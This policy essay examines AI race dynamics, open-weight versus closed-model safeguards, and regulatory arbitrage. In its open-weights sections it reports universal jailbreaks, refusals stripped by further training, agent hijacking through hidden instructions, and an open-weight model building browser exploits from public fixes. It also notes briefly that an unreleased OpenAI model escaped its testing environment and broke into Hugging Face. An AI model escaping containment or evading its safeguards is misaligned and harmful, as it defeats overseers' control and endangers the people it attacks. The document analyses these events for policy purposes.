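The model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is closer to the case of a leader-only rule. In it, three identical laboratories divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. The laboratory that finishes first is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

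Gan measures danger as a total hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−*H*. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces *H* by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures (3, 0.0025, 0.075 and 0.5) the requirement is about 0.083. If one rule bound all three laboratories, none could gain on the others, and a month's delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of only 0.0025.

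Gan then restrained one laboratory and let the other two respond.

| Share of computing the restrained laboratory spends on capability research | Rivals' share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little, but the restraint achieves only 27 to 30 per cent of what a common rule would. The rivals would instead respond to slight restraint by speeding up if the prize were smaller relative to what each laboratory keeps no matter who wins. The 75 per cent risk is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When Gan assumed 25 per cent instead, a common rule cut the risk to about 4 per cent.

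Whether a leader-only rule resembles the third column or the last depends on whom it exempts. If the followers are too far behind to compete for the prize, a rule on the three leaders binds every competitor. But Gan's formula implies that a fourth laboratory finishing six months after three tied leaders would have an 18 per cent chance of the prize, against 27 per cent for each leader. The best open-weight models lag the leaders by about six months, so on these figures an exempt follower is a serious competitor.

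Gan also found that laboratories use part of any safety gain to go faster. When safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the risk fell from 75 to 66 per cent. It would have fallen to 63 per cent if the laboratories had not sped up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about firms that can watch and react to each other. In its model of two firms, knowledge about safety improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, the leader stops at a chosen distance and waits, even though the follower keeps racing to catch up. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible.

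Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Disclosure therefore helps here, whereas it usually hurts in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh's version is closer to the AI industry, where developers release new models every few months and can change course in between. But their leader waits only because a disaster would ruin it too. Losing control of a powerful AI might do that, but extortion against a badly defended company does LeadCo little harm.

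### When one optimist is enough

An exempt developer can undo a leader's restraint even if it isn't trying to compete. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each member independently estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether the action is taken.

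If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single member wrongly goes ahead with a probability of 16 per cent. For *N* members, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.84^*N*,

which is about 50 per cent for four members and 82 per cent for ten. Suppose ten developers could each publish the weights of a model that would do more harm than good. A law that stops the two largest would reduce the probability of publication only from 82 to 75 per cent.

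Extra developers add less risk when their errors aren't independent, and developers who read the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues recommend more caution as the group grows. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should act only if it estimates the action's value to be above 1, not merely above zero. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the whole lesson and defends acting alone.

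A regulated firm could instead conclude that its own restraint achieves little, because someone else will probably release the capability anyway.

### What companies and people do

OpenAI wrote something like this reasoning into its safety policy in April 2025, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles the most serious risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an adjustment could meaningfully increase smaller harms and still meet that last condition. OpenAI also promised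 to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause allowing adjustments.

The clause shows that OpenAI thinks competition might one day justify weaker precautions, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has weakened any. OpenAI promises to acknowledge such a change publicly, so outsiders should be able to tell if it makes one.

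Such a clause could matter more now that California can enforce companies' frameworks. A developer whose framework lets it weaken safeguards in response to a rival could do so without risking a fine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for the Californian law, applies "relevant parts" of the older approach. If the clause is among them, a release by an exempt rival could lower the standard that California enforces. The EU's AI Act leaves less room for this, because the duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the Act itself rather than the company's own framework.

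Governments can respond to rivals in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that could slow their developers if they think other countries aren't doing the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the underlying belief that extra speed always does more for national security than oversight would by reducing risks. A legislature that holds this belief may weaken the legal minimum, and competition could then lead firms to drop precautions that the law had required.

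*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how competitors react to one another. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent.

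Players did choose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Those who were ahead tended to be more careful. If companies behave similarly, a rule that leaves LeadCo in front would weaken its voluntary precautions less than one that puts it behind. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players were also individuals playing for small stakes, without the boards, investors and regulators that companies have.

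### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make developers more careful. In a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals adopt it to avoid losing staff, customers or public respect. Amodei concedes that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real" but considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it.

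The main evidence comes from Anthropic's recruiting. Many new employees say they joined because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access may be another example. According to Amodei, the White House accord of September 2026 then called for similar steps across the industry.

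Both examples come from Amodei, who heads a company that benefits from a reputation for safety. He doesn't say which practices other companies adopted, or whether those companies kept them when doing so became expensive. The accord may owe little to Anthropic's example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but worries that candidates might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which fits Amodei's account, but it finds limited evidence on how well such measures work in the long term.

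Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy, since a company has more influence on others when it leads, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in practices does not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

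The race to the top also works only on companies that compete for the same people and customers. FollowCo probably interviews many of the same engineers as LeadCo and sells to the same businesses, so it could lose both by being careless. OpenCo hires in another country and gives its weights away, and few of its recruits or users would choose between it and LeadCo based on safety.

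## Do open-weight models make the safeguards on closed models pointless?

A closed model's safeguards hinder a determined criminal only on tasks that no open-weight model can do. By late 2026, open-weight models could break into small, poorly defended networks and write attacks on the Firefox browser, but in Epoch AI's tests the open-weight model GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome. These safeguards therefore still have some value against misuse, though that value shrinks as open-weight models catch up. They also protect the closed model's own customers, whichever open-weight models are available.

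### Which safeguards survive a download

Filters, monitoring and account bans require control over access, as AISI points out, so they don't cover copies that users run themselves. A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but users can often reverse that training easily.

| Safeguard | On a closed service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | The user can leave them out |
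| Monitoring for abuse | The developer sees the traffic | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans and identity checks | The developer chooses its customers | Anyone with the file can use it |
| Repair and recall | The developer can fix or withdraw the model | Old copies stay as they are |
| Trained refusals | Work alongside the filters | Present at first, but further training can remove them |
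| Dangerous material left out of training | The model lacks the knowledge | The model still lacks it, unless someone supplies it |

Safeguards on closed models fail too. The research group Far.ai tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. But xAI and Google can repair their models for every customer at once. An open-weight developer could fix such a flaw in its own service and its next release, but not in the copies people already have.

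Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company that runs the model for them. That company could filter requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. But it has less reason to, because a customer who dislikes its filters can use the same model through another host.

### How open-weight models respond to harmful requests

CAISI gave GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June 2026 model, 30 hacking requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench that had no openly malicious purpose, and it never refused to continue.

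The safety non-profit SaferAI saw no refusals at all from GLM-5.2 on its offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, The Next Web reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2's compliance may be because, as CAISI's two results suggest, it checks for stated bad intentions and so helps anyone who leaves them out. The task alone doesn't show whether the person asking is a criminal, since security testers also write exploits for a living.

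CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how fully, so the answers may have been wrong.

In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. The institutes had turned off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the tests don't compare their refusal rates with Kimi K3's.

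*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, released in August, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor and gains if customers think open-weight models are dangerous, but Epoch, which doesn't sell models, met no refusals when it used GLM-5.3 to attack browsers.

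All these tests probably understate the problem. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it only tried different wordings, while someone who runs the model privately can remove the refusals altogether.

### From a published fix to a working attack

Epoch's browser study is the clearest public demonstration of how an open-weight model can help an attacker. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the updates reach users. In the meantime, an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects. This used to take considerable time and expertise, or access to a restricted model.

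In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between September 17 and October 26. The model had up to 48 hours per version. For all six, it built a web page that read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page in that version, even if they didn't click on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

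Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment, or more than $16,000 per version on average. An attacker who reused the set-up would pay closer to $1,000 each time.

GLM-5.3 could not compromise Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 trying. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed another flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so similar attacks should now be harder.

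No company that hosted the model blocked the work. Ament and colleagues described it as a security exercise, but say that a real attacker's actions would have looked the same. They don't claim that open-weight models favour attackers overall. They mainly recommend that software makers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Firefox and Chrome already release weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

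### The weakest-model argument

An attacker who can choose between models will use the most capable one that doesn't get in the way. Let *C* stand for what LeadCo's closed model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards, and *O* for what the attacker can do with the best unguarded alternative. The most that LeadCo's safeguards can prevent is then

max(0, *C* − *O*).

This falls to zero when OpenCo publishes a model as capable as LeadCo's. The formula uses a single number for capability, but models differ in what they do well, so it has to be applied to one kind of task at a time.

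For exploits, the difference between *C* and *O* is still large when the closed model is new. In Z.ai's own tests, published on the *GLM-5.3* model card, its model solved 130 of 869 exploit-writing tasks within six hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. GLM-5.3 therefore failed at least 163 of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved. An attacker who wanted help with one of those would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards or find another way.

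The difference nearly disappears when GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, is compared with an older closed model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The ability that safeguards withheld in April was rare then but had become fairly common by September.

Longer attacks remain harder for open-weight models. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

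In biology, *O* is much less certain. SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on its biology tasks, but a test of answers can't show whether someone could carry out the laboratory work. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. These obstacles reduce what any model adds, open or closed. They don't make the safeguards on a closed model pointless, because its refusals still matter if it gives better help with the difficult steps than open models do.

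Price gives attackers no reason to return to closed models, because open-weight models cost less to use. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, tasks cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. Actual costs may differ, because AISI didn't run the open-weight models on their developers' own services.

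The hardware needed to run a large open-weight model is an obstacle only for people who won't rent it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 24 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory the model needs while running. Z.ai has also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and would fit on ten such cards, or on five if compressed to half a byte per parameter. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn thinks just about anyone with some savings can run Flash day and night.

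The skill required is a bigger obstacle for attackers, though not for long. Epoch tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but its researchers still put a lot of effort into building the set-up. If someone shared a set-up like this, the next attacker could skip most of that work. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to a security consultant in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

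The argument also holds only if every attacker who is refused by one model tries another. An angry employee who asks a familiar chatbot for help sabotaging a company's files may give up when it refuses. Nobody has measured how many people safeguards stop in this way, and those people are probably not the attackers who would do the most damage.

Some safeguards on closed models protect honest users from other people. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and a model working for an honest user follows them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known attack CAISI tried, but failed sooner than the American closed models when an automated system kept generating new attacks. A company whose assistant reads its email benefits from the closed models' extra resistance no matter what OpenCo has published.

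### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The marginal risk of an open-weight release is likewise the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If ten similar models are already online, an eleventh adds little risk, and blocking it would deprive honest users of its benefits for almost no gain in safety.

OpenAI used this reasoning before it published gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as good as they could make it at biological and hacking tasks. The resulting model was weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and only slightly more capable at biological tasks than other open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

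But every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model gives attackers 50 points of help on some scale, and a regulator forbids any release that adds more than three points. Five developers then release models one after another, each adding two points. Every release passes, but attackers end up with 60 points of help, a level no one ever decided was acceptable.

A regulator could avoid this by measuring from a fixed baseline, such as what people can do without any AI model. The three American state laws tend towards this approach, since they don't let a developer discount a danger on the grounds that another foundation model already gives the same information. But a fixed baseline attributes all ten points to the fifth developer, even though blocking its release would have kept only two from attackers. The marginal figure is the right one for deciding whether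 to block a particular release, while the fixed one is better for deciding how much to spend on defence.

Marginal risk also depends on timing. If OpenCo would publish a dangerous model one month before a rival published an equally capable one, blocking OpenCo's release would keep that capability from attackers for only a month.

Testing a model at release can also miss capabilities that later training will bring out. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to the training it added afterwards. By its own figures, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in two months. Few attackers could repeat Z.ai's work, but a government or another company might do something similar with the published GLM-5.2. Training a model for harm before release, as Wallace and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than testing only the version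 its developer intends to publish.

### Can safeguards survive release?

Developers would have an answer to the weakest-model argument if they could publish a model that stayed safe after people modified it. Refusals are easy to remove because the model still contains the knowledge it was trained to withhold. A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning it in the first place.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, using a list of suspicious terms and then a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge but performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge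 by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. These models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, which try to suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it.

The attacks in that experiment were cheap. By the standard formula, training on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

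which is about 11 hours' work for one A100 chip at full speed. A well-funded attacker could do far more, although collecting enough relevant text might be harder than paying for the chips. The models were also less than a hundredth of the size of GLM-5.3, and a larger model may work out missing facts from related ones.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects most against a person who doesn't know what to look for, and less against someone who has the right papers but needs help understanding them.

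Filtering also depends on finding nearly all the dangerous documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained small models so that material labelled as dangerous changed only a reserved set of parameters, which they then deleted. This method was less affected by mislabelled documents than filtering was. In one test, they removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, and restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after an earlier unlearning method. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works on a model near the frontier.

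Neither method works well against hacking. A developer can leave papers on making pathogens out of the training data without harming a model's ability to write contracts, but a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it extended the model's training. This was partly deliberate, since Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding security flaws. Z.ai could have skipped that practice, but the model's strong programming skills would probably still have given it some ability to hack.

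Durable safeguards are therefore more promising for biology than for hacking. They would also have to become common among open-weight developers to affect *O*, since an attacker needs only one capable model without them.

### The case for open weights

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open-weight models. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, according to Axios, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. GLM-5.2 was useful because of the same lack of refusals that had worried SaferAI. Investigators have to examine the attacker's code, and a filter that blocks everything resembling an attack will block that too.

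Closed developers can give trusted defenders a less restricted model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But such a programme helps only the organisations it admits, whereas anyone under attack can download an open-weight model immediately. Open-weight models are also cheaper, so small organisations can check their software more often. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, expects GLM-5.3 to be "a boon for defensive security work". Z.ai says its GLM models have found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them critical or serious.

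Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both may be right about different defenders. Mozilla fixed the flaw that Epoch reported and sent the update to its users, but a hospital with old equipment may take months to install a fix.

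Open weights also let people study a model without its developer's permission. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own Model Transparency team's work, requires access to the weights. Researchers working on durable safeguards, for example, need to modify a model to test whether users could remove its safeguards. Developers of closed models give some outsiders special access, but they choose who gets it and can set conditions.

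Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A law firm or clinic can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending client or patient details to an AI company. It can also count on the model not being changed or withdrawn. When the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers who had built products on them could do nothing, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

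There is little public evidence so far that open-weight models have caused serious damage. Blanco reports that Lambert, the Olmo 3 researcher, found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. This is mildly reassuring but weak evidence, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used, and developers have no records of how private copies are used. In August, the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, which suggests that some use goes beyond experiments.

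### What the industry asked for

The American technology industry made its case for open-weight models in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. The release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, at a time when the Trump administration was considering action against open-weight models. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face, and it had 235 by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

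The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because a few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask for computing power for researchers, shared training data and evaluation tools, and they don't want premature restrictions.

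The letter's economic arguments are strong, and even Amodei, who disputes its claims about safety, agrees with much of what it says about economics. Its safety argument relies on a comparison with open-source software, where many people inspect the code and fix its flaws. The comparison works for accidental flaws, because users want the repaired version and will install it, but not for misuse, because an extortionist has no reason to replace a model that helps with attacks with one that refuses.

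Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Hugging Face depends on developers who share models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring any laboratory that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers who now start with Chinese models, partly because American releases are irregular, could then plan around American ones.

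This would give honest users a better choice without relying on a ban, but it would do little about attackers, who could keep using Chinese models. If the risk evaluation compared each American model with what was already online, every Chinese release would allow the Americans to publish something more dangerous. A fixed limit on risk would avoid that, but the American models might then fall so far behind that developers went back to Chinese ones. A lab that disliked the terms could also give up the antitrust protection and keep its models closed.

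### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but did not publish the weights that day. Its announcement, quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), described "clear dual-use risks" and a staged release in which selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a planned two-week delay for safety evaluations and security work. Z.ai published the weights roughly on schedule, and the model card showed over 410,000 downloads in one month.

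Z.ai, a Chinese company that the American state laws probably don't cover, held back its flagship model in a very competitive market. This counts against the assumption that exempt developers take no precautions. But Z.ai also had something to gain, since it launched a service for finding software flaws at the same time and presented the model as a tool for defenders.

The two-week delay was short, however, compared with the six to seven months by which GLM-5.3 trailed the leaders in hacking. Selected partners could use the two weeks to look for flaws in their own software, but many organisations need longer just to install a fix. Later tests by Anthropic and Epoch showed that the delay didn't produce strong refusals either. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes that approach as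 permanent, unlike Z.ai's temporary one.

An open-weight developer can choose its users, watch what they do and withdraw the model, just as LeadCo can, but only until it publishes the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, so any precaution that depended on controlling access had to come before then.

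## Do developers move, restructure or withhold products to escape regulation?

Developers have kept AI products out of Europe or launched them there late, but there is no well-documented case of a leading developer moving its headquarters or splitting itself up to avoid an AI safety rule. Several have threatened to leave and then stayed. A developer that publishes its weights has little need to move or split up, because people in a regulated market can download its model whether or not it complies.

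Regulatory arbitrage means changing location, corporate structure or place of release to avoid a stricter rule. How well it works depends on what triggers the rule. If a rule covers only companies or data centres inside a territory, a developer can escape it by moving its operations elsewhere. If the rule covers anyone who supplies customers in the territory, the developer must also stop supplying those customers.

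Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a provider can do this through paid access, a cloud service or a free download from a public site. If LeadCo, the large American developer in the earlier example, moved to Singapore but kept its European customers, it would still have to comply.

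### Moving the company

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, the bill Newsom later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. When California passed SB 53 a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Their staying is only weak evidence that the warning was unfounded, because SB 53 is a much lighter law.

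A developer that moved would lose many researchers to rivals, because they would refuse to go. New York's law covers models that a company deploys in the state, so LeadCo couldn't escape it by moving to Texas. Moving between California, New York and Illinois would also achieve little, because their laws are so alike.

The best-known relocation by an AI company had motives other than escaping rules on AI development. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and laid off most of its Chinese staff. Press reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and to access to chips. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had far less to move than a developer that trains its own.

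American developers can also try to escape state AI laws by asking the federal government to override them, which is cheaper than relocating. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, every developer would be free of them without having to move.

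### Training somewhere else

Training is easier to move than staff, because engineers can operate distant chips over a network. Chinese companies have rented foreign data centres to get access to chips rather than to avoid safety duties.

The place of training can matter under copyright law. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, in Britain for training on its photographs. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, where the law it relied on applied. The AI Act avoids this gap by requiring a copyright policy from anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. Its safety duties also apply regardless of where training took place, so LeadCo would not escape them by training abroad if it then sold the model in the EU.

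### Keeping a product out of the market

Meta has withheld models from Europe. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded at the time that the download pages on Hugging Face also blocked access from the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the exclusion. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, but its 2024 dispute with regulators was mainly about using Europeans' posts as training data, which is a matter of privacy law.

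Meta's exclusion puts European developers at a disadvantage without keeping these models away from European users. Meta lets companies based outside the EU sell products containing the models to European customers, so a company in Boston can sell in Berlin a product that a Berlin start-up isn't allowed to build.

It may not release Meta from the AI Act either. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer avoids responsibility for a model that reaches Europe inside someone else's product only if it has clearly ruled out such use. In that case, the company that brings the product to Europe takes on the developer's duties. Meta's licence probably fails this test because it expressly allows such products. Meta has time to decide what to do, since the Commission's *General FAQ* says developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

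The licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator from the Chinese technology company Tencent (2025), does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. A company elsewhere that built the model into a product and sold it in the EU anyway might take on a model developer's duties without having the training records needed to fulfil them.

Other companies launched late in Europe instead of staying away.

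| Product | First release | EU release | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Not specified |

All four products reached Europe before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, so these delays aren't evidence of how companies respond to safety rules. They do show that large companies will make European customers wait while they settle a legal problem. Kumar and Manning mention that compute thresholds could similarly make companies less willing to release models that exceed them. Open-weight models trail the leaders by about three to eight months, so a European customer who waited that long for LeadCo's model might find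 that OpenCo, the open-weight developer, already offered something similar.

Whether withholding pays depends on how much the company earns in Europe. The Commission can fine a big developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. If the EU supplies a share *s* of that revenue and the company keeps a fraction *m* of its European sales as profit, the European market is worth more each year than a maximum fine when

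*s* × *m* > 0.03.

A company with 20 per cent of its revenue in Europe and a 30 per cent profit margin there makes a European profit equal to 6 per cent of its worldwide revenue. It would lose money by leaving even if it expected the maximum fine every year. If only 5 per cent of its revenue came from Europe, that profit would be 1.5 per cent of worldwide revenue, and leaving might be cheaper than risking the fine. This calculation ignores the cost of complying, which would make leaving more attractive, and the harm to the company's reputation from abandoning its customers, which would be a reason to stay.

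A developer can't always escape regulation by keeping a model in-house. In the European Commission's view, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model internally for work essential to a product it sells to others. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that in-house models fall outside the EU AI Act. Whether the Act covers such models became a practical question after OpenAI revealed that a model it used only for internal research had played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face.

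Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice, which PPC Land reported in July 2025, does not exempt it from the duties the code covers. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. A company that doesn't sign must find another way to comply, and the European Commission expects it to report how. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, published in August 2025.

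### Splitting the company

A developer could try to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws by splitting into smaller companies. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this. The laws add up the revenue of companies under common control, so the developer would have to give real control of each part to different owners. It would then lose control over some of the staff, chips and customers that made it a leader.

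The duties are too light to justify moving, restructuring or withholding products. If the framework, reports and audit cost a company $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of its revenue at the $500 million threshold. Heavier duties might make avoidance worthwhile. In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in a 2016 study that unusually many firms have just under 50. An AI company with sales of $510 million might likewise postpone a contract until January to stay below the threshold, but a company with sales in the billions can't avoid the duties that way.

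### Reaching users through downloads and intermediaries

A developer that publishes its weights can reach regulated customers at almost no cost, without opening an office, selling a subscription or even knowing who they are. It remains legally responsible for the model even if it uploads it to someone else's site, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. In practice, though, the regulator may have nobody within reach to hold responsible.

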